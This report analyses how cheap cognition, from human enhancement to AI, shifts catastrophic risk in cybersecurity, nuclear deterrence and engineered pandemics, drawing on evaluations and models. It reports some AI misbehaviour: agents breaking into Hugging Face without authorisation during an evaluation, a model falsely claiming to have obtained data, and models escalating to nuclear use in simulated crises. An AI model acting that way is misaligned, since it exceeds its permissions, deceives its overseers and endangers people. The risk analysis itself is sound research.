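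Brain implants have so far mostly restored abilities that people had lost. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS, which destroys the nerves that control muscles. She produced 62 words a minute, compared with around 150 in ordinary conversation, and about one word in four was wrong. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported about 97% accuracy for a man with the same disease. Implants from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, have let paralysed people control a computer cursor.

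A few trials have tried to improve thinking itself. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) worked with 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. When the recordings suggested that a patient would fail to memorise a word, a computer stimulated part of the brain, which raised the chance of later recall by about 15%. This is a much smaller achievement than making a healthy scientist more insightful. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that healthy people would gain much from implants, because the eyes already deliver information faster than the brain can make sense of it.

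### Persson and Savulescu's warning

In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement could make a catastrophe more likely even if it worked perfectly. Smarter people would advance science faster, and scientific progress gives more people access to weapons of mass destruction. It is also easier to do great harm than great good. For example, a driver can kill a dozen pedestrians in seconds but may never get a chance to save a dozen lives. So a tiny malicious minority, which any large population will contain, is enough to cause disaster.

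They concluded that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement, by which they meant stronger altruism and a stronger sense of justice. They thought this might require drugs or genetic changes as well as education. They saw faster cognitive improvement as a danger until moral enhancement arrives.

Elizabeth Fenton, a bioethicist, replied in 2010 that failing to enhance people is dangerous too. Nobody knows how to make people reliably more moral, and finding out would require the same scientific progress that worries Persson and Savulescu. Holding science back would also deprive people of discoveries that could protect them. The philosopher Mark Walker argued in a 2009 essay, *Ship of Fools*, that creating people wiser than ourselves is our best chance of avoiding extinction. He doubted that unenhanced humans could manage this century's technologies or agree to give them up.

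Persson and Savulescu accepted in a 2011 reply that moral enhancement would need further science, and that humanity would have to face greater danger to get it. They defended giving special weight to even slight risks of an enormous catastrophe. That principle favours caution about cognitive enhancement, but it also counts against delay. If nuclear arsenals already carry a state risk, years spent waiting for moral improvement add to the chance of catastrophe.

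The philosopher John Harris questions whether moral and cognitive enhancement are separate. He thinks prejudice rests partly on false beliefs and bad reasoning, so he considers education and cognitive enhancement the most promising ways to make people behave better. An essay in Slate connects this with Steven Pinker's theory that rising IQ scores helped reduce violence, because abstract reasoning lets people see things from someone else's point of view. The essay also gives the counterexample of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, a Harvard-educated mathematician whom a higher IQ would probably have made more dangerous.

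### Does intelligence make people safer?

There is some evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) sorted volunteers by their scores on a reasoning test and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Groups with higher scores learned to cooperate much more. The effect was strong when cheating brought a quick gain but a later loss, which suggests that these players were better at working out what was in their own interest. The same skill could help rival governments keep an arms treaty, but it gives less protection against an attacker who doesn't expect to face the other side again.

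Intelligence also helps people predict events. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2015) studied a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies and found that people who scored higher on reasoning predicted world events more accurately. Practice and open-mindedness also helped. But a review by Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak (2013) found that intelligence has little to do with myside bias, the habit of judging evidence in favour of what one already believes. A highly intelligent leader who misreads a rival's intentions may therefore find better arguments for the misreading instead of correcting it.

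The most plausible benefit of cognitive enhancement may be fewer accidents. The Slate essay distinguishes "agential terror", in which someone causes a catastrophe on purpose, from "agential error", in which someone causes it by mistake. People with higher IQs have better health and a lower risk of early death, perhaps because they make fewer mistakes in avoiding illness and injury. If they also make fewer mistakes when handling pathogens or nuclear weapons, enhancement would reduce agential error. This evidence is indirect, and wealth may explain part of the link between IQ and health.

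Greater ability can make deliberate attacks worse. Before the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, it had tried and failed to use biological weapons. Although it had members with scientific training, lack of skill seems to have limited the harm they did. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that engineers are heavily over-represented among violent Islamists, so technical education is no guarantee against extremism. Engineers may be drawn to such groups for reasons unrelated to intelligence, but Persson and Savulescu's argument depends only on a few capable people having terrible aims.

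### Enhancing a few people or many

The effect depends heavily on how many people are enhanced. If 3% of a generation, close to the current share of US births that follow IVF, gained 7 IQ points, the average would rise by only 0.2 points. If everyone gained 7 points, the share of people with an IQ above 130 would rise from 2.3% to 6.3%. If designing some weapon required an IQ of 130 (an invented threshold), almost three times as many people could do it, and the number able to work on defences would grow just as much.

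Bostrom calculated that a 1% improvement in the thinking of the world's 10 million scientists would speed up science about as much as adding 100,000 scientists. Partly for this reason, he saw a strong initial case for pursuing enhancement vigorously. But the calculation covers all of science, including work that creates new dangers.

If a society enhanced only a few people, it could choose who they are. A government could in principle offer an effective treatment to vetted scientists who work on pandemic defence, although this would also give a small group unusual power. Embryo selection does not allow this control, because nobody can vet an embryo's future loyalties. The choice is also mostly up to parents, who want advantages for their children. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, expects use to spread for that reason despite the clinical uncertainty.

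### Smarter humans instead of smarter machines

Some people who fear AI see human enhancement as a safer alternative. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want an international halt to its development and regard augmenting human intelligence as one of the more promising ways to use the time. Much smarter researchers might work out how to build AI safely, or at least recognise when a plan would fail. An enhanced person also starts with human motives, whereas training can give an AI motives that nobody intended.

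The most obvious objection is the delay, since a halt would have to last at least 25 years if the researchers came from embryo selection. The gain might still be too small. Seven extra IQ points would raise the share of people above 145 from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 200 in the selected group, but would not produce minds beyond the existing human range. Faster methods are speculative. In 2023 two writers on the forum LessWrong, GeneSmith and kman, proposed editing many genes in the brains of living adults, but nobody has shown that this is safe or that it would raise their intelligence.

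We also don't know how far human motives would survive a drastic change to the brain, and ordinary human motives include ambition and the rivalry that worried Vinge. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison is still reasonable if the changes are modest, because we have long experience of living with very intelligent people and none with superintelligent machines.

Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner. Yudkowsky himself argued in 2013 that faster economic growth would increase the danger, because many teams can work on AI capabilities in parallel, while safety work depends more on slow steps done in sequence. Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the same institute, expected cognitive enhancement to be harmful largely for this reason. A halt to AI development would remove most of this objection while it lasted, so the case for augmentation depends heavily on whether governments could enforce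 one.

Bostrom saw reason for optimism even without a halt to AI development, because enhancement could help safety research more than it helps the rest of AI development. He argued that intelligence matters most when people cannot learn from their mistakes. Developers can improve an AI's abilities by trial and error, but they may get only one chance to keep a superintelligent system under control.

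## Do attackers or defenders gain more from cheap cognition?

Cheap cognition helps both people who want to cause harm and people who want to prevent it. The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with how easy it is to prevent or survive an attack. Cheaper cognition can shift this balance by enabling more people to attack, or by changing what each side achieves with the same effort. Cybersecurity offers the most direct evidence, because both sides already use AI there. For nuclear weapons, the evidence consists mostly of simulations and arguments.

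### Mass destruction in more hands

Most people who would like to destroy a city have no means of doing it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with cheap everyday materials. Banning nuclear physics would not keep the method secret, because someone would leak or rediscover it, and the materials would be too common to confiscate. A few people would use such a bomb out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, so many cities would be lost. Bostrom considers it a matter of luck that real nuclear weapons require material that is very hard to produce.

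Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

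A weapon can create this kind of vulnerability by being very easy to make or very destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilisation probably would not last long. Bostrom also describes technologies that would give powerful states a strong reason to attack first, such as a reliable way to track nuclear-armed submarines. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

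Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls the worst such inventions "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen expects science under present institutions to find some eventually, and superintelligent AI to find them much sooner. He cites Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry but still insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Before physicists understood chain reactions, even a well-informed person had little reason to think such a weapon possible.

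But attackers need more than understanding. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. The bottleneck is fissile material, which a few governments control fairly well, as he notes in *Which Future?* (2026). An AI system that explained bomb design perfectly would not give an attacker any plutonium. Cheap cognition therefore spreads danger fastest in fields where the bottleneck is knowledge and skill. Software is the clearest case, and some of biology may be similar.

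The economist Robin Hanson objected in a 2018 post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see a data series for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking that showed the often-claimed growth in the damage small groups can do. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone today cannot kill more people than someone could 200 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose enormously up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

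The lack of a trend is good evidence against the claim that the world has been growing steadily more vulnerable, but weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns a threshold. In his thought experiment about easily made nuclear weapons, a graph of the harm done by small groups would have looked flat until the year of the discovery.

Nielsen offers a rival view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governance stays as it is. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a spectrum, because the danger of an invention depends on its surroundings. For example, a pathogen that would devastate one population might not harm one that is already immune. He suspects that people's positions reflect their training, with physicists and chemists readier than economists to believe that there are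 destructive possibilities in nature still to be discovered.

Critics also object to Bostrom's remedies. He argues that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require far more preventive policing and global governance. Hanson complains that Bostrom's paper says almost nothing about the new dangers these could bring. In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Tabarrok (2022) argues that a global surveillance state might increase existential risk, and that fast, broad technological progress could lower the chance of drawing a black ball. Bostrom holds that the case for surveillance and global governance is only as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable, and nobody knows how to estimate that probability.

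### When both sides get the same tools

If a new tool helps attackers, defenders can usually get it too. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, points out that computing has become about ten million times cheaper without giving hackers an obvious lasting advantage. A follow-up post, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, argues that the more a new weapon threatens, the more its targets can afford to spend on stopping it. If $10,000 of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, for example, the navy would pay for almost any countermeasure that cost less than the carrier.

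This reasoning works best when the owner of the target sees the danger in time and would bear the whole loss. A navy has the motive and the money to protect its ships, but a small company that runs part of a power grid may spend too little on protection because it bears only a fraction of the cost of a blackout. Defenders also have to coordinate. Nielsen argues in *Which Future?* that protection against new threats often depends on responses across a whole society, and that institutions respond more slowly than technology changes.

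Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, study what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Their first example is a border wall. A wall along half the border does little because attackers can go around it, so spending the same amount again to finish the wall adds far more safety than the first half did. In their models of ground invasions and attacks on software, more investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

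The software model concerns flaws that an attacker has discovered and the defenders have not. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker finds 100 × *p* of them on average, and the defenders miss each one with probability 1 − *p*. If the defenders fix everything they find, then

flaws open to attack = 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.1, nine flaws are open. If better tools raise *p* to 0.5, the number rises to 25, because the attacker finds many more flaws and the defenders still miss half of them. At 0.9 it falls back to nine. At 0.99 it is one, because the attacker knows about almost every flaw but the defenders have already fixed nearly all of them.

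Garfinkel and Dafoe identify conditions that are enough to produce this pattern. Fully protecting a point must stop the attack there, and an attack that fails at every point must fail as a whole. With enough investment, the defenders must be able to protect every point. At lower levels of investment, the attacker must be able to find gaps. The basic model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws during the contest.

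The table shows the example with some of its assumptions changed. The figures are invented, but they show how easily the defenders' eventual advantage can disappear.

| Assumption | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders fix everything they find | 9 | 25 | 9 | 1 |
| Defenders fix half of what they find in time | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 | 50 |
| The system has 300 flaws instead of 100 | 27 | 75 | 27 | 3 |
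| Only the attacker's tools improve; defenders stay at 0.1 | 9 | 45 | 81 | 89 |

Slow patching does the most lasting damage. If defenders fix only a share *s* of the flaws they find before an attack, the number left open to the attacker is 100 × *p* × (1 − *s* × *p*), which rises until *p* reaches 1 ÷ (2*s*). Because *p* cannot exceed 1, better tools on both sides keep helping the attacker in this model unless defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find in time.

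New code can also undo progress. If AI lets programmers write three times as much software with the same number of flaws per line, *p* has to rise from 0.9 to about 0.97 just to return to nine open flaws. (Programmers could instead use AI to write code with fewer flaws, which would move the count in the other direction.)

Unequal access can be worse than either, since an attacker with the new tools would face a defender with the old ones. The number of attackers also matters. If ten attackers search independently at *p* = 0.1, at least one finds an unfixed flaw in about 59% of cases, compared with 9% for a single attacker. At *p* = 0.99, extra attackers make almost no difference, because one attacker alone finds nearly every flaw.

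Some departures from the model favour defenders. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap leaves the attacker fewer to exploit. If, at *p* = 0.5, defenders find 80% of the flaws the attacker finds, instead of the 50% expected by chance, the number left open falls from 25 to ten.

At *p* = 0.99, an average of one flaw is open, and the chance that at least one is open somewhere in the system is about 63%. Most flaws don't give an attacker control of anything important, and a well-designed network has several layers of protection. But a defender who needs to stop every attack has to do much better than one who only wants to reduce their number.

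The model also assumes that defenders can repair a weakness once they know about it. In rough notes titled *Offense Defense Balance* (2025), Tom Cunningham compares this with a case where defenders can only watch weak points, and have limited attention. In that case, better search favours the attacker. For example, if defenders can watch 20 of 100 weak points, an attacker who finds 90 will, on average, find 72 that are unwatched.

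Cunningham has another reason for expecting AI to help forgers. A better detector helps people check a property they can observe directly, such as the quality of a shipment of wool. It may not help them tell whether a message came from a colleague, because a perfect imitation looks exactly like a real message. He therefore guesses that AI will help defenders find software flaws but help attackers send deceptive emails. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* argues from differences like this that there is no single offence-defence balance.

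### What AI has done to cybersecurity so far

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested how well AI models released over 18 months could attack simulated computer networks, known as ranges. One range imitates a company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert well over ten hours. With the same amount of computing, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 9.8. Ten times as much computing improved a model's results by up to 59%.

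Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole company range in three of ten attempts when AISI tested it in April 2026. By May, a newer version had finished it in six of ten. The newer version also finished a second range, which imitates an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had finished the second range.

AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks. In December 2025 it reported that they were doubling about every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth a year instead of almost threefold. The two newest models tested exceeded even the faster trend. These estimates share the weaknesses of METR's, including a shortage of long tasks.

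The ranges are also easier to attack than well-protected networks. AISI's ranges had no human defenders responding to the attack and did not penalise models for setting off alarms. Success on them shows that a model can take over a weakly defended network. Many real organisations have networks like this, but nuclear command systems are probably better defended. Models have also used these abilities outside simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face without authorisation during an evaluation.

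In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained information that it had not. The campaign shows how AI can let a capable group attack more targets with the same staff, but not that a beginner could have done the same.

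OpenAI now treats this ability as a possible source of catastrophe. Its safety framework has two main danger levels, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI made this judgement itself, and a developer has reasons both to understate a danger and to advertise a powerful product. The rating also describes what the model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

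The same abilities help defenders find flaws, and have already done so on a large scale. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a competition for automated systems that find and repair software flaws. Of the flaws the organisers had planted, the finalists together found 86% and fixed 68%, up from 37% and 25% a year earlier. They fixed almost four-fifths of what they found, well above the half that the model requires. In April 2026, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser that fixed 271 flaws Claude Mythos Preview had helped to find.

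Real organisations fix flaws much more slowly than competition software does, because they have to test each repair and install it on every machine. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that, once repairs were available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to exploit. The security company Mandiant found that the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. The two figures cover different sets of flaws, and neither measures the effect of recent AI. But if defenders need weeks and attackers need days, many systems are on the side of the patching threshold that favours attackers.

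Developers have responded by giving defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI limits Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers and plans to widen access for defenders through its Daybreak programme. In the example of 100 flaws, if defenders have *p* = 0.9 and attackers still have 0.1, attackers find one flaw that defenders missed, compared with nine when both have the same tools.

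The head start helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws and that more than 99% of them remained unpatched. The head start may also be short. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that openly downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, and no developer can restrict access to a model once people have downloaded it. Three months is long enough to patch a browser that updates itself, but not to patch the control systems of a power station that shuts down for maintenance once a year.

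Cheap cognition may therefore make the best-maintained software safer and the rest more vulnerable. Large software companies can continuously find and fix flaws in their own products. Hospitals, water companies and small utilities run old equipment, often with few security staff, and attackers can choose among them. An ordinary cyberattack on one of them would fall far short of a global catastrophe. The larger danger is that many essential systems fail together, or that an attack interferes with nuclear weapons.

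### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A country confident that it can retaliate has little reason to fire first. Governments protect this ability by hiding weapons in submarines or moving missiles around on land. If AI could find all of these weapons, a rival might hope to destroy them in a surprise attack, and their owner would have a reason to use them before losing them.

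Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND described this danger in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), drawing on 2017 workshops with experts on AI and nuclear security. Some participants thought AI would remain too limited to matter, while others feared it could be dangerous because enemies could fool it. Geist and Lohn concluded that AI might undermine nuclear stability by 2040. Even AI that didn't work could have this effect, because a government might act rashly if it believed that a rival's AI could find its weapons. They also saw possible benefits, such as better monitoring that reassures each side that the other is not preparing an attack.

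Their report predates large language models, but finding hidden weapons has changed much less than AI has. Satellites can photograph roads more often than in 2018, and software can search the pictures faster than people can. But an attacker still has to track every missile launcher, despite cloud, tunnels and decoys, until a warhead reaches it. At sea, the limits on detection include how far sound travels and how many sensors a navy can place. Better analysis can extract more information from a faint signal, but it can't recover a signal that no sensor received.

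In a 2025 computer simulation by Chinese engineers, an AI system that combined data from many sensors and predicted a submarine's movements cut the submarine's chance of escape to about 5%, according to the South China Morning Post. The result suggests how much AI could help once a search is under way, but it gives little guidance on how to find a quiet submarine that could be anywhere in a large part of an ocean.

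Even a high success rate against each submarine might not be enough to disarm a country. If an attacker destroys each of *n* submarines independently with probability *q*, the chance of destroying them all is *q*ⁿ. With eight submarines at sea, that chance is 0.4% when *q* is 0.5 and about 66% when *q* is 0.95. Britain keeps at least one submarine at sea, and with only one the chances are 50% and 95%. Assuming independence is optimistic for the defender, because a new method that found one submarine would probably work against others of the same design.

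Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that AI is unlikely to remove a major power's ability to retaliate soon. An attacker would have to destroy almost everything the other side could retaliate with at nearly the same moment, and could never rehearse the whole operation. Their argument fits the physical evidence, but it is less reassuring for countries with small arsenals, and it doesn't resolve Geist and Lohn's concern about what governments believe.

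Missile defence makes partial tracking more dangerous. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat missile attack as a probable exception to their usual pattern. If an attacker fires *A* missiles, defenders fire *D* interceptors spread evenly among them, and each interceptor hits with probability *P*, then

missiles that get through = *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D* ÷ *A*)

Suppose *P*, the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, is 0.8, and defenders independently fire two interceptors at each missile. On average, four missiles get through when 100 face 200 interceptors, and 40 get through when 1,000 face 2,000. Proportional growth on both sides therefore favours the attacker, because the defence cannot stop every missile. Between nuclear powers this is stabilising, since the missiles that get through make retaliation credible.

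If a first strike destroys 80 of the 100 missiles, the remaining 20 face ten interceptors each, and the expected number that get through falls from four to almost zero. The real number would be higher, because a single design fault or decoy could defeat many interceptors at once. The United States has also had only 44 interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles, far fewer than the 200 in this example. The example still shows why a rival might worry about tracking and defence together, even if neither would disarm it alone.

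A partial advantage can also encourage an arms race. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and then whether to attack. States do best when defence is much easier than attack, and worst when attackers have an intermediate advantage, because each state then pays for a large arsenal and any war is long and destructive. When attackers have a very strong advantage, wars in the model tend to be smaller and quicker. That result is hard to apply to nuclear weapons, but the finding about intermediate advantages is relevant. A country that fears an attack could destroy part of its arsenal can build more missiles or keep them ready to launch at once, and either response may frighten its rival.

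### Minutes to decide

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take half as long. After officers have confirmed a warning and reached the president or another leader, that leader may have only a few minutes to decide whether to launch before the attack lands. In 1983, sunlight reflected from clouds caused Soviet satellites to register five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more.

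AI could give leaders more time to decide by combining satellite and radar data faster than people can. But they might also plan to respond faster, especially if they expect a rival's AI to find and strike their weapons within minutes. Whether leaders end up with more time depends on how governments use the minutes they save.

Better warning could also change how much leaders trust an alarm. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, that the system never misses an attack, and that it gives a false alarm once every ten years. The chance that any particular alarm is real is then about 0.4%. If AI cuts false alarms to one every 100 years, that chance rises to about 3.5%, so 96 of every 100 alarms are still false. (All these figures are invented.)

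Leaders would face far fewer false alarms in this example. But an official who has never seen the system make a mistake may be less inclined than Petrov was to doubt an alarm. The risk of a mistaken launch falls only if the chance of launching in response to each false alarm rises less than tenfold. AI could also introduce a new kind of error, because its training data would consist mostly of simulated attacks and include no real ones.

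In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not cover the earlier stages, when AI might sort data, rank threats or suggest responses. The person making the final decision could still have little time or independent information to question the AI's output.

### Machine advice in a crisis

Several groups have studied what language models recommend when they play national leaders or their advisers. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five tended to escalate unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, so the result is mainly useful as a starting point.

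The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, then built a larger test. Its *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025) compared seven models using 400 expert-written scenarios and more than 66,000 questions and answers. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. The test was large enough that these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But the models answered separate questions, so the test didn't measure how they would respond to an opponent's reactions.

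For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play each other in 21 simulated crises between nuclear powers, over 329 turns in total. On each turn, the models could choose actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though full-scale nuclear war was rare. No model ever surrendered or fully gave way, even when losing badly.

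The 95% figure is not an estimate of how often AI advice would lead to nuclear use in reality. Payne ran only 21 games, all with the same three models and all designed around escalation, and a model may respond to a simulated crisis as a game to win. No humans played under the same rules, so the study can't show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been.

For an earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate teams of players in the same crisis. The humans' and models' choices agreed considerably overall but differed significantly on some individual actions. The models' behaviour also depended on how the researchers instructed them, so a government could make an advisory system more cautious through careful design, or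 unintentionally make it more aggressive.

The effect of the advice depends on whether leaders follow it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, and those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much. Over-reliance then levelled off as knowledge increased. The participants were members of the public making decisions with no lives at stake, so the pattern may differ among trained officers. Still, it suggests that brief training could leave an officer more willing to accept a machine's mistake than no training would.

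In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when a crisis had no fixed end, but became much more willing to escalate when it faced a deadline. A test without a deadline would have made it look safer than it was under time pressure like that of a real nuclear alert.

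## How does AI change the risk of an engineered pandemic?

An engineered pandemic starts with the deliberate or accidental release of a pathogen that people have built or altered. Making such a pathogen depends more on skill and less on scarce materials than making a nuclear weapon does, so AI that teaches the skills could raise the risk. Researchers have studied this risk with surveys, models and a laboratory trial, and have quantified it more than most other ways AI could contribute to a catastrophe.

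### Early tests and a sceptical review

Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's success at a task compared with the tools they had before. In 2023, Emily Soice and colleagues had students with no scientific training ask chatbots about pandemic pathogens, and warned that chatbots would make such pathogens widely accessible. But the study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show how much the students would have learned from a search engine. RAND then ran a study with 45 people, and OpenAI ran one with 100. Both compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant difference.

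Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed this work in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk. They also stressed that getting information is only an early step, because an attacker still needs equipment, materials and practical skill. Their conclusion applied to models such as GPT-4, which are now obsolete, but their advice to examine the whole chain from intention to release and run more realistic experiments has held up better.

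### What experts expected

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2025) reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters of the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when participants assumed that, by early 2026, AI had matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to diagnose and fix problems in laboratory experiments. Assuming any of several other AI capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the generalists largely agreed with the experts.

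An annual risk of 0.3% implies about a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade, and an annual risk of 1.5% implies about a 14% chance. But 100,000 deaths is far below the usual thresholds for a global catastrophe. An epidemic large enough to meet them must be less likely, and the survey's headline figures don't show how much less.

Most of the experts expected AI to reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040. But OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists on the test in April 2025, months after the survey. The institute also thought models had probably already reached another listed capability, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

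A later survey suggests that forecasters did not conclude that the risk had risen to 1.5% a year. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people after o3 had passed the test. Their median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, so the comparison is rough. The estimates may differ because the experts in the earlier survey imagined AI passing the test in a world where it had also advanced in many other ways. A model then passed it much sooner, without those other changes.

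The institute also asked about safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. This fell to 0.4% if three conditions held:

- Developers had to keep the most capable models private instead of letting anyone download them.
- Those models had protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals.
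- Large economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

Together, these measures removed about nine-tenths of the added risk. But anyone can already download models that are only a few months behind the best private ones, so the 0.4% figure applies to a world with stricter rules than ours.

### From test scores to a yearly risk

A test score doesn't say how many people will die. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to bridge this gap for attacks by "lone wolves", meaning one to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He estimates the chance that they build a virus and cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. For each group of potential attackers,

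yearly chance of an epidemic = *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E*

*A* is the number of people in the group and *L* is the share who could make a virus in a laboratory. *O* is the share of those who could also get the materials and escape detection. *R* is the share who would try in a given year, and *E* is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. Multiplying these five factors by the number of deaths such an epidemic would cause gives the expected deaths per year.

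Righetti compares the present with a scenario in which a trial finds that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus, and a panel of experts rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. He also assumes that AI doubles the success rate of biologists with laboratory PhDs, and that twice as many people outside that group would try once success seems more likely.

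The table shows his central values before and after this change. The last column multiplies them together, with *O* at 67% for the PhDs and 26% for everyone else, and *E* at 20%. (Righetti's tables label *O* as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his totals fit only if it is the share who succeed.)

| Group | People | Could make a virus | Would try each year, per million | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
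|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.12% → 0.24% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.03% → 0.69% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.01% → 0.21% |

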